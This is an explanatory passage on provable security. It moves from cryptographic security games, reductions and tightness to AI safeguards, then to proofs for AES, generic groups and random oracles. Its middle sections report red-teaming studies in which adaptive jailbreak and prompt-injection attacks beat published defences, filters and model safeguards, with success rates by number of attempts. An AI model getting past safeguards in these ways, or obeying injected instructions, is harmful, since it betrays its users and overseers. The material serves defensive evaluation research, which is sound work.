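# Provable security of AI safeguards against known classes of attack

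## What does it mean to prove a system secure?

Provable security is a method cryptographers use to prove mathematically how well a system withstands attack. They specify exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as success, then prove that no attacker within those limits succeeds more than a stated fraction of the time. The proof usually assumes that some mathematical problem takes too long to solve. When cryptographers cannot prove a system secure against every attacker, they sometimes prove it secure against a class of attacks that includes all the known ones. Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to AI safeguards. A safeguard is any mechanism meant to keep an AI system from causing harm under attack, such as a filter on what users type, training that makes a model refuse certain requests, or a watermark in the text it generates.

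Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its chatbot. The filter is a smaller AI model that reads every message first and blocks requests for, say, instructions for making a poison. The company claims that the filter resists attack. It may have evidence, such as a hired team that spent a month trying to get past the filter and failed. But that evidence covers only the methods one team thought of, and the claim covers every attacker. Nobody could prove the claim as stated, because it doesn't specify whether the attacker has a copy of the filter, how many tries the attacker gets, or whether one useful hint about the poison counts as a success or only a full recipe. Security engineers call a written answer to such questions a threat model.

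"Attack" also needs defining, because attackers can reach an AI system at several points. A jailbreak is user input that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, trace some jailbreaks to safety training that covers only plain text and a few common languages, although the model understands much more. Prompt injection puts instructions into content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. Here the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

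An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a model misread it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips material into the data a model learns from, so that a flaw becomes part of the model. In slides from 2025, NIST said an attacker needs to poison only about 0.001 percent of the data, or one item in 100,000.

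The company's filter makes jailbreaks harder. It does little against poisoned training data, and if it checks only what users type, it won't block attacks in web pages that the chatbot opens.

### The security game

Encryption had the same trouble with the word "secure" for most of its history. Designers proposed a cipher, other people tried to break it, and it counted as secure until someone succeeded. In *Proofs Probable*, a Communications of the ACM profile of the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who won the 2012 Turing Award, their colleague Mihir Bellare says that in 2,000 years, people "had never seriously asked themselves what it means to break a cryptographic system".

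Goldwasser and Micali asked it as graduate students, and the method of provable security comes from their answer. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, required that an attacker with realistic computing power be unable to extract any information at all about a message from its encrypted form, the ciphertext. Cryptographers now usually state this as a security game, a formal contest with a rule for deciding who has won. One player is the adversary, which is the attacker as a proof describes it: an algorithm with stated powers, information and computing budget. The other, the challenger, runs the honest system. Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, a course note from the University of Texas, gives a simple form of the game, which amounts to this:

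1. The challenger picks a secret key at random.
2. The adversary picks two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and sends both to the challenger.
3. The challenger flips a coin b, which comes up 0 or 1, encrypts the message m_b and sends back the ciphertext.
4. The adversary outputs a guess b′, and wins if b′ = b.

The adversary wrote both messages, so it only has to work out which one the challenger encrypted. This is about as easy as code-breaking can be. If the adversary still fails, it also cannot work out the first letter of a message or tell an order to buy from an order to sell. The two messages must be the same length because a ciphertext normally reveals the length of its message, and the definition does not require encryption to hide it.

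An adversary that ignores the ciphertext and guesses will win half the time, so a raw winning rate means little. What counts is the advantage, the adversary's improvement on guessing:

Adv = | Pr[b′ = 1 when b = 1] − Pr[b′ = 1 when b = 0] |

An adversary that answers "1" in 60 percent of the games where the coin shows 1, and in 50 percent of the games where it shows 0, has an advantage of 0.10 and wins 55 percent of games overall. Some definitions instead use the win rate's distance from one half, which is 0.05 here. Pure guessing has advantage 0, and an adversary that is always right has advantage 1. The encryption scheme is secure, in the sense of this game, if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks towards zero faster than any polynomial rate as the key gets longer.

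Whether a scheme counts as secure depends on the rules of the game. In a stricter version, the adversary may send as many pairs of messages as it likes, and the challenger uses the same key and the same coin flip throughout. Any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext now loses. The adversary first sends a pair in which both messages are "yes", which shows it the ciphertext for "yes". It then sends "yes" and "not" as a pair and checks whether the same ciphertext comes back. Its advantage is 1, although the same scheme may give it no advantage in the single-message game. Encryption must therefore be randomized, so that "yes" produces a different ciphertext each time. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest recalls in the Turing Award profile that this requirement surprised many people.

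In both versions the adversary knows exactly how the scheme works and lacks only the key. The military cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs laid down this principle in 1883: a system should be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing inconvenience. *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a chapter of the textbook Joy of Cryptography, gives practical reasons for it: algorithms are hard to keep secret, a leaked algorithm takes far longer to replace than a leaked key because someone has to invent a new one, and outside experts cannot examine a secret design. Secrecy also weakens a proof, because every fact that must stay secret for the proof to hold is another assumption that could be false. A company can still keep its filter private, but a proof about the filter should hold against an adversary who has a copy and can try out thousands of messages before sending one. People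 who test AI defences call the human counterpart an adaptive attacker, meaning someone who knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

### From an attacker to a solver

Once winning is defined, a security proof must show that no attacker can win. There are infinitely many possible attack algorithms, so no one can check them one at a time. Cryptographers instead use a reduction, which is a proof that any successful attack on the system would also solve a problem they believe to be hard. That belief is called the hardness assumption.

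Goldwasser and Micali's scheme is simple enough to show the whole argument. It encrypts one bit at a time, using a public number N that is the product of two large secret primes. A number is a "residue" modulo N if it is the remainder when some square is divided by N. For example, if N is 15 and we leave out numbers that share a factor with 15, every square leaves a remainder of 1 or 4, so 1 and 4 are residues while 2 and 8 are not. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of N can quickly tell residues from non-residues. When N has many hundreds of digits and the primes are secret, no published method can do so in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The sender encrypts a 0 as a random residue and a 1 as a random non-residue of a type that the known quick tests cannot pick out.

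The sender needs a way to produce non-residues without knowing the primes, so the public key contains a non-residue z as well as N. The sender picks a random number r and sends the remainder, after division by N, of r² for a 0 or z·r² for a 1.

Now suppose that somebody has an adversary that wins the security game against this scheme 55 percent of the time. The reduction uses it as a component in a solver for the residue problem:

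1. The solver receives N and a number z, and has to decide whether z is a residue.
2. It passes N and z to the adversary as if they were an ordinary public key.
3. The adversary names its two messages, 0 and 1. The solver flips a coin, encrypts the chosen bit by the usual recipe and returns the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses. If the guess is right, the solver answers "non-residue", and if it is wrong, "residue".

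If z is a non-residue, the adversary sees the genuine scheme and guesses right 55 percent of the time. If z is a residue, then z·r² is a random residue, just as r² is, so encryptions of 0 and 1 look exactly alike and no adversary can do better than 50 percent. The solver therefore answers "non-residue" more often when z is a non-residue, and a few thousand repetitions with fresh random choices make the difference clear. An efficient attack on the encryption would thus yield an efficient method for telling residues from non-residues, so if no such method exists, neither does the attack.

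The solver runs the adversary without relying on how it works, so the argument also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which a month of testing cannot do. Damgård's *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* gives a case where the lack of a reduction did real damage. An older version of PKCS#1, a standard for encrypting with RSA, produced error messages during decryption that leaked information. Daniel Bleichenbacher used the leak to read protected messages without solving the mathematical problem behind RSA. If there had been a reduction for a game in which the adversary sees such error messages, the attack would have provided a way to solve that problem, but it was no help in solving it.

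### How much a reduction loses

The solver in this example does little more than run the adversary repeatedly. Other reductions are far more wasteful, and the waste comes straight out of the guarantee. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, measure it by a ratio. Say that the adversary runs for time T and succeeds with probability ε, and that the solver built from it runs for time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. Then

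tightness gap = (T′ · ε) / (T · ε′)

Cryptographers call a reduction tight when this number is small and loose when it is large. If the gap is 2⁴⁰ and the problem has "128-bit hardness", meaning that solving it takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the theorem guarantees only that breaking the system takes at least 2¹²⁸ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ steps. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about eleven trillion years for 2¹²⁸ steps, but only about ten years for 2⁸⁸. To get a 128-bit guarantee, the designer would have to start from a problem with 168-bit hardness, which means longer keys and a slower system. Damgård mentions reductions in which the solver needs the square of the adversary's time. If the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, such a proof guarantees only that breaking the system takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, and a laptop can perform that many elementary operations in minutes.

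Koblitz and Menezes report a far larger gap, 2⁵⁰⁴, for one reasonable choice of parameters in a central theorem about lattice-based encryption, a family of schemes meant to resist quantum computers. With a gap that large, the theorem gives no usable number.

A system whose proof has a gap may still be as strong as its designers hoped, and someone may later find a tighter proof of the same result. But sometimes the gap reflects a real weakness. Proofs for a single user often lose a factor of n when cryptographers extend them to n users, and Koblitz and Menezes describe attacks on message authentication codes (short tags that show who sent a message) that run n times faster when the attacker can settle for any one of n users. With a million users, that reduces security by about 20 bits. They advise never treating a large gap as a minor issue until a better proof removes it. Damgård defends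 loose reductions because they still rule out shortcuts of the PKCS#1 sort, which is where most design errors lie in practice. Both views are right, because a loose reduction is decent evidence that a design has no hole in it but poor evidence for any particular number in a specification.

### Three kinds of statement

People say "provably secure" of results that differ a good deal in what could overturn them.

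A few results are unconditional, meaning they need no hardness assumption. The standard example is the one-time pad, where sender and receiver share a random key with as many bits as the message, and the sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1. For any message and any ciphertext of n bits, exactly one key encrypts that message to that ciphertext. Every ciphertext therefore has probability 1/2ⁿ whatever the message, and the adversary's advantage is zero even with unlimited computing power. The key must be as long as everything the two parties will ever send, because they can safely use each part of it only once. The proof still depends on assumptions about the real system, which Joy of Cryptography lists: the key is truly random, the adversary learns nothing about it, and the adversary cannot measure how long the computer took or how much power it drew.

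Most results depend on a hardness assumption, like the one for the residue scheme. A fast method for recognising residues would break that scheme, and nobody knows how to prove that no such method exists. This is one reason why Damgård prefers "security reduction" to "provable security", while Koblitz and Menezes prefer "argument" to "proof". The quality of the assumption matters as much as the logic that follows it. Damgård asks for problems that are simple, natural and well studied, and warns that with a careless choice the theorem amounts to little more than the claim that the system is secure if it is secure.

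The remaining results hold only in a restricted attack model, which allows the adversary only certain operations. Many proofs, for instance, replace a hash function (a public function that scrambles data into a short fingerprint) with a perfectly random function that the adversary can query but not inspect. Damgård points out that such a proof covers at most the attacks that ignore the hash function's inner workings. Researchers have built artificial systems that are secure in this model but insecure with every actual hash function. An attacker can get around a result of this type by doing something the model left out, without a breakthrough on a hard problem. Many theorems combine a restricted model with a hardness assumption, and either one can fail.

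A conditional proof for the company's filter is hard to imagine at present. It would have to show that anyone who gets a forbidden request past the filter has thereby solved a well-studied hard problem, and requests in ordinary language offer no obvious candidate for that problem. It is also hard to define when an attacker has won. Villa and colleagues note that no algorithm can define when an AI system's answer is correct or useful, so their games assume a rule that sorts good answers from bad. They also require separately that the system work properly when nobody is attacking it. Without that requirement, a filter that blocks every message would be perfectly secure. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, said in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that research on the weaknesses of machine learning resembled the cryptography of the 1950s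 and 1960s in its reliance on methods that seem to work but lack proofs.

A proof in a restricted model is possible, though, and a small one requires only counting. Suppose a forbidden request has 200 characters from an alphabet of 100, and the adversary can replace one character. There are 200 × 99 = 19,800 possible altered messages. If the company runs the filter on all of them and it blocks every one, the company has proved that no single-character replacement gets this request through. With three replacements, there are more than a trillion altered messages, and checking them all becomes expensive. The model does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request from scratch.

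## Why is testing against known attacks not enough?

Developers usually test a safeguard by running attacks that have worked before and counting how many get through. The company with the chatbot filter might gather 1,000 published jailbreaks and find that its filter blocks 990. This result is useful because many attackers only copy what they find online. But an adaptive attacker would start from the ten that got through, or study how the filter works and write something new. The test is even weaker if the company trained the filter on a similar list.

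In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the defences had let almost nothing through in their designers' own tests, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at USENIX Security 2026.

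### Twelve defences

The team attacked the defences with gradient-based, reinforcement-learning and search-based programs, and with human contestants. For each defence they chose an attacker they expected to do well. They allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could beat the defence at all, not how much work it would take. The table gives the results for the automated attackers.

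| Defence | Mechanism | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt: marks which text the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt: repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt: adds wording optimised to stop harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on examples of attacks | every case tested |
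| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 95% |

The prompting defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching looked excellent against a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested them with the ready-made attacks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents (systems that act for a user, for instance by sending emails), and as few as 1 percent of the attacks succeeded. Against adaptive attacks, the defences did not seem to affect which kinds of attack worked.

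Training did not help much more. The fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 percent of the time, according to its designers, while the adaptive search succeeded 96 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image models, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks throughout training did help there, but it gave resistance only to the kind of attack used.

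Many of the injections that got past the filters read like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. The automated attacker could see how confident the filter was in each decision, which a real attacker might not be able to do. But human contestants, who had less feedback, also got past the filters. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

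MELON illustrates Kerckhoffs's principle. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76 percent of the time, and one who knew the full design succeeded 95 percent of the time. Keeping the design secret would have given only a little protection.

For the human test, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants beat every challenge. On a subset of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them, and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. This result pools the efforts of many people, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the automated search. But it is still relevant to popular products, which many people attack.

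The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the team did not test them all in the same way. None of the 12 defences works by restricting which actions an agent may take, and that approach needs its own adaptive tests.

Nasr and colleagues write that testing a defence against attacks can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They advise designers to try to break their own defences by hand before publishing them, and to release code so that outsiders can try too. Companies should give human testers the details of every defence in the system. Automated attacks are a useful minimum test because they can expose a broken defence, but a defence that survives them may still be weak. People should also check the scoring, because attackers can fool the AI models that many teams use to judge whether an attack worked.

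The same problem had already appeared with adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke defences that had looked strong in their designers' tests. Many attacks on image models use the gradient, a calculation of how each small change to the image would shift the model's answer. Some defences only disrupted that calculation, so the standard attacks failed. The model's mistakes were still there, and an attacker who adjusted for the disruption could find them. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well today than image defences were a decade ago.

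### After the first attempt

Even an attacker limited to a fixed list of attacks can try more than once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which drew on a competition where thousands of experts refined attacks against leading models. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models and measured how often an attacker succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for Opus 4.5.

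If every attempt independently had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The last column below shows this prediction for p = 4.7 percent.

| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

So the attempts were not independent draws with equal odds, probably because some test cases are much harder than others. If 37 percent of the cases could never be broken and each attempt on the rest succeeded 7.5 percent of the time, the overall success rates would be 4.7 percent after one attempt, 34 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100, which is very close to what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures of easy and hard cases would also fit these three rates, and the cases that were never broken may only need more attempts or better attacks.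 But if something like this is right, the 4.7 percent average describes individual cases poorly, and an attacker who can choose the target will choose an easy one.

It also means that nobody can calculate the success rate at 100 attempts from the rate at one. The programmer Simon Willison transcribed the figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro from Anthropic's chart: 12.5, 60.7 and 92.0 percent. On a single attempt, attacks succeeded more than two and a half times as often against Gemini 3 Pro as against Opus 4.5. After 100 attempts, the ratio was about one and a half.

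Newer models do much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July figures for attack success rates, which were 0.2 percent after one attempt and 2.0 percent after 15 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. After 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5 percent for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the same test. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays a single robustness score for GPT-6 Sol, which isn't comparable with success rates after a given number of attempts.

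These figures come from a new test, so they do not continue the Opus 4.5 series. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, the test consists of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. It replaced the old test once Claude models were close to a perfect score, but it is still a fixed list of attacks. Opus 5 is a real improvement over Opus 4.8 on equal terms. The comparison with other companies' models deserves a little more caution, since Anthropic helped to build the test.

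Anthropic warns against relying on fixed lists of attacks, citing Nasr and colleagues, and uses an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan called Shade. When Opus 4.5 operated a computer with extended thinking, which lets the model reason for longer before it acts, Shade failed in every case, even with 200 attempts. Anthropic concluded that it needed stronger attacks. Three months later, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for the next model, Opus 4.6. When that model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, attacks succeeded in 17.8 percent of cases after one attempt and 78.6 percent after 200, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards. In a coding environment, no attacks on it succeeded. The new model may have been weaker on graphical interfaces, or the attacks may have improved, but either way the zero for Opus 4.5 did not predict the later results on graphical interfaces.

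Attack success rates also depend on what is counted. In a test of browser use, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4 percent of individual attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded could be far higher.

### Attackers that learn from failure

Hard cases make the success rate lower than independent attempts would give, but learning raises it, because an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. Jain, Hartmann and Li tested this in *Adaptive Adversaries*, using AI models as the attackers. In each of 21 scenarios, the attacking model read the defending model's replies and changed its approach over up to 15 rounds. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds.

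The attackers succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time in the first round, depending on the defending model, and 8.3 to 19.0 percent of the time over 15 rounds. Fifteen independent attempts at 1 percent each would have about a 14 percent chance of at least one success, so the later attempts against the weakest defender seem to have been better than the first. A company that tested only opening messages would have concluded that all the defending models were almost perfectly safe.

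The overall rates also hid large differences between the models in individual scenarios. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3 percent) and GPT-5.4 (11.1 percent) were statistically indistinguishable across the 21 scenarios, but in one scenario attackers succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and 7 percent of the time against GPT-5.4.

These attackers needed no human to write the attacks, and their attacks had little in common with those in existing test sets. They also missed many attacks that would have worked. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they got up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model found. A safeguard that survives one AI attacker may therefore fail against another of similar ability.

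Companies now sell this kind of testing. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models with automatically generated attacks, modelled on real incidents, during long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports that its attacks succeeded against the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for which it says no other known benchmark has a successful attack. The company has an interest in finding weaknesses, but a single working attack is easier to verify than a claim that none exists.

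### The price of an attack

A success rate after ten attempts doesn't reflect how much computation each attempt took. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure that computation by counting arithmetic operations. For each model and type of attack, they calculate the average computation an attacker has used by the point where half of the attacks have succeeded.

The study covered ten fairly small models with freely available weights. A gradient-based attack needed about 400 trillion operations to reach the halfway point against Qwen2.5-7B, which has seven billion parameters. A simple template-based attack needed about 23 trillion, and after ten steps it had also succeeded more often, 94 percent of the time against 73. Within the same model family, going from half a billion to seven billion parameters multiplied the computation needed for the gradient attack by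 20, while the computation for the template attack rose less than threefold. An attacker can use whichever attack needs less computation.

Extra safety training lowered the success rate of an iterative attack on Qwen3-4B from 98 to 75 percent, but raised the success rate of the gradient-based attack from 36 to 67 percent. A developer who tested only one of these attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the training affected resistance to the other.

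Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders need only make attacks too difficult to be worthwhile, not impossible. Security engineers think about safes and passwords this way, and it makes sense for crimes such as spam, where the attacker wants a profit. It is less reassuring when one success could do great harm. The attacks in these experiments also take very little computation by cryptographic standards. Four hundred trillion operations is between 2⁴⁸ and 2⁴⁹, while designers of encryption commonly aim for 2¹²⁸. Nasr and colleagues similarly refuse to count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

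An experiment measures how much effort the known attacks take. Someone may later find an attack that takes less, so the result is an upper limit on the effort needed to break the system. A tight reduction gives a lower limit, provided that its hardness assumption is true and the attacker stays within the rules of the security game.

### Trying some attacks and covering all of them

The best result a test can give is that no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5, with extra protections switched on, withstood the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the model will meet, we could be 95 percent confident that the attacks' true success rate is below about 2.3 percent. But attackers look for whatever the testers left out, so the scenarios aren't a random sample.

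Suppose 20 of the 19,800 one-character variations of the forbidden request get past the company's filter. A tester who tries 1,000 variations at random has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures, while an attacker who tries them all is certain to find one. To prove that the filter blocks every variation, the tester would have to try all 19,800.

Nobody can test every member of a class such as all possible rewordings of a request. A proof about such a class has to use a property that all its members share, so that the conclusion also holds for attacks nobody has tried.

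## How can one prove security against every attack of a known kind?

Cryptographers usually find such a property by studying attacks that have already worked. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the known attacks on the system and on others like it.
2. Find the structure they share.
3. Define a restricted attack model that allows the adversary to do anything with that structure, including things nobody has tried.
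4. Prove that no adversary in the model wins, or that winning would mean solving a problem they believe to be hard.

Suppose that every jailbreak known to beat the company's filter swaps up to three letters for look-alike symbols. A useful threat model would let the adversary replace any three characters with anything, because a model that allowed only the known swaps would cover the known attacks but miss an attacker who chose a different symbol. The broader model makes the theorem harder to prove, but the theorem then also rules out attacks that nobody has thought of. The definition of winning can also be generous to the adversary. Cryptographers often count an early step towards an attack as a win, even if nobody knows how to complete the attack.

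### Counting active S-boxes in AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a block cipher, meaning that it encrypts data in fixed-size blocks, here 128 bits. It treats each block as a four-by-four grid of bytes. With a 128-bit key, it puts the grid through ten nearly identical rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, shifts the rows so that the four bytes of any column land in four different columns, mixes the bytes within each column, and flips each bit where that round's key has a 1.

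In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits and follows the difference through the rounds. The round key does not change the difference, because it flips the same bits in both messages. Shifting and mixing change it predictably. Only the S-box adds uncertainty, and only at bytes where the two messages differ. Cryptographers call those bytes, and the S-boxes that process them, active. In AES, a given input difference at an active S-box produces a given output difference for at most 4 of the 256 possible inputs, so the probability is at most 2⁻⁶.

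A differential trail lists the difference at every round, and its probability is roughly the product of the probabilities at its active S-boxes. An attacker looks for a trail with few active S-boxes that covers all but the last two or three rounds. If the predicted difference appears often enough, the attacker can use it to check guesses about the key for the remaining rounds.

Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES under the name Rijndael, proved in *The Rijndael Block Cipher* (1999) that every trail over four rounds has at least 25 active S-boxes. They chose the mixing step so that, for any column with a difference in it, the active bytes before mixing and the active bytes after mixing add up to at least five. One active byte therefore spreads to all four, and two spread to at least three. The rest is counting:

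1. Take a column that is active when it enters round 2. It has just come out of the mixing step of round 1, so it accounts for at least five active bytes in rounds 1 and 2 together. In the same way, each active column that enters round 4 accounts for at least five in rounds 3 and 4.
2. Now follow one active column through the mixing step of round 2. It has at least five active bytes before and after mixing. The bytes before mixing came from different columns, and the next shift sends the bytes after mixing to different columns. So the number of active columns entering round 2, plus the number entering round 4, is at least five.
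3. Five columns with five active bytes each make 25.

The probability of any four-round trail is therefore at most (2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰. For any chosen difference there are 2¹²⁷ pairs of 128-bit blocks, so on average at most 2⁻²³ pairs follow a given trail. An attacker who encrypted every possible block would have at most about a one-in-eight-million chance of seeing the trail once. The proof does not require listing the trails or assuming that some computational problem is hard, and it holds for every key.

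The same count works against linear cryptanalysis, in which the attacker looks for a set of input bits and a set of output bits whose sums are both odd or both even noticeably more or less than half the time. The correlation is twice the probability of that agreement, minus one. For an AES S-box it is at most 2⁻³, which corresponds to agreement 56.25 percent of the time. With 25 active S-boxes, the correlation of a linear trail is at most 2⁻⁷⁵. An attacker needs about 1/c² messages to detect a correlation c, which is 2¹⁵⁰ here, but only 2¹²⁸ different blocks exist.

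These theorems bound the probability of single trails, but a differential attacker sees only the differences at the start and the end, and many trails may connect the same two. If 2³⁰ trails, each with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰, connected them, the end difference would appear with probability 2⁻¹²⁰, which is high enough to be useful. Daemen and Rijmen (2001), in *The Wide Trail Design Strategy*, say that limiting trail probabilities is sound design but "doesn't result in a proof of security". They argue that when every trail is improbable, an end difference can be likely only because many trails each happen to be followed by a pair of inputs. Which trails are followed depends on the key, so an attacker could hardly predict the result. This argument assumes that trails behave almost independently. Researchers had already seen trails cluster in some other ciphers, and Daemen and Rijmen left open whether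 this happens in ciphers built like AES.

The strongest attack on shortened versions of AES at the time was the Square attack, which the trail bounds don't cover. The attacker encrypts 256 messages that take every possible value in one byte and agree everywhere else. After three rounds, the 256 values at each position still cancel out when added, whatever the key. An extended version breaks six rounds with about 2⁷² encryptions, far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every key. The designers knew of no attack on more than six rounds that was faster than trying every key, so they added four rounds as a safety margin. They conceded in their proposal that nobody can make more than speculative statements about unknown attacks.

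### Groups with random labels

Many digital signatures and key-exchange methods use a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. In the groups that matter here, every element can be written as gˣ, the result of combining x copies of a single element g. Computing gˣ from x is easy. Finding x from gˣ is called the discrete logarithm problem, and cryptographers have no proof that it is hard in any actual group.

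Many algorithms for the discrete logarithm problem, finding x from g and gˣ, only combine group elements and check whether two results are equal. They would work in any group because they do not depend on how its elements are written down. Shoup (1997) analysed all such algorithms at once in *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems*, using what cryptographers now call the generic group model. In this model, each element has a random string as its label. The adversary gets the labels of g and gˣ, and can submit any two labels it holds to an oracle, a black box that combines the first element with either the second or the second's inverse and returns the label of the result. If p is the largest prime factor of the number of elements in the group, an adversary that makes m queries finds a random x with probability at most of order m²/p.

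The proof is short when the group has exactly p elements. Every element the adversary obtains is g raised to some power ax + b, where the adversary knows a and b but not x. A fresh label is just a random string, so the adversary learns something useful only when two different expressions give the same label. If 3x + 5 and x + 19 match, for example, then x = 7. But two different expressions of this form agree for at most one of the p possible values of x. After m queries the adversary has at most m + 2 expressions, which form (m + 2)(m + 1)/2 pairs. Allowing one more chance for a blind guess at the end,

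Pr[success] ≤ ((m + 2)(m + 1)/2 + 1) / p ≈ m² / 2p

Shoup makes this rigorous by choosing x only after the adversary has finished. Until two expressions collide, the labels look the same whatever x is, so the adversary cannot notice the delay.

In a group where p is about 2²⁵⁶, an adversary that performs 2⁸⁰ operations succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻⁹⁷. The bound reaches one half at 2¹²⁸ operations. Known generic algorithms solve the problem in roughly √p operations, so no proof in this model could give a much better bound.

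The result needs no hardness assumption, but it does not cover algorithms that use the way elements are written. In some groups the elements are whole numbers, and attackers can factor them into small primes. These index-calculus methods take far fewer than √p steps, and Shoup states that the theorem has no bearing on them. But in many standard elliptic-curve groups, generic algorithms are still the best known. In *The Structured Generic-Group Model*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu (2026) write that the right conclusion from a generic bound is that "any fast algorithm must be non-generic".

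Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues repeated the four steps with index calculus among the known attacks. Their adversary has the usual oracle and also a rule for combining certain labels without a query. In the group of the numbers 1 to 6 under multiplication modulo 7, for example, the rule might allow any product that stays below 7. The adversary can then combine 2 and 3 to get 6 on its own, but it needs a query to combine 3 and 4. If the rule involves a fraction δ of the elements of a group of prime order p, then in some versions of the group every adversary that makes m queries has a success probability of at most order m²/p + δm. To beat the generic algorithms in a 256-bit group, an attacker would therefore have to exploit the structure of more than about one element in 2¹²⁸.

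Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues show that, when the rule is adapted to whole numbers, a basic index-calculus algorithm makes nearly the fewest possible queries. They have not yet modelled more advanced versions such as the number field sieve, so this wider model still leaves out some known attacks.

### Hash functions as random oracles

Proofs in the random oracle model replace a hash function with a perfectly random function, H. Every function with n-bit outputs is equally likely to be H, and everyone, including the adversary, can learn H(x) only by asking an oracle. The oracle can pick n random bits for H(x) when someone first asks for it, then return the same bits whenever anyone asks again.

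Bounds in this model again come from counting. If the adversary wants an input whose hash equals a given value, each new query succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so m queries and a final guess succeed with probability at most (m + 1)/2ⁿ. If it wants any two inputs with the same hash, there are about m²/2 pairs of queries, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the bound is about m²/2ⁿ⁺¹. For a 256-bit hash and 2⁸⁰ queries, these bounds are about 2⁻¹⁷⁶ and 2⁻⁹⁷.

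The model leaves out attacks that trace differences through a hash function's rounds, as with a block cipher, because H has no rounds.

### Zero-tests that leak

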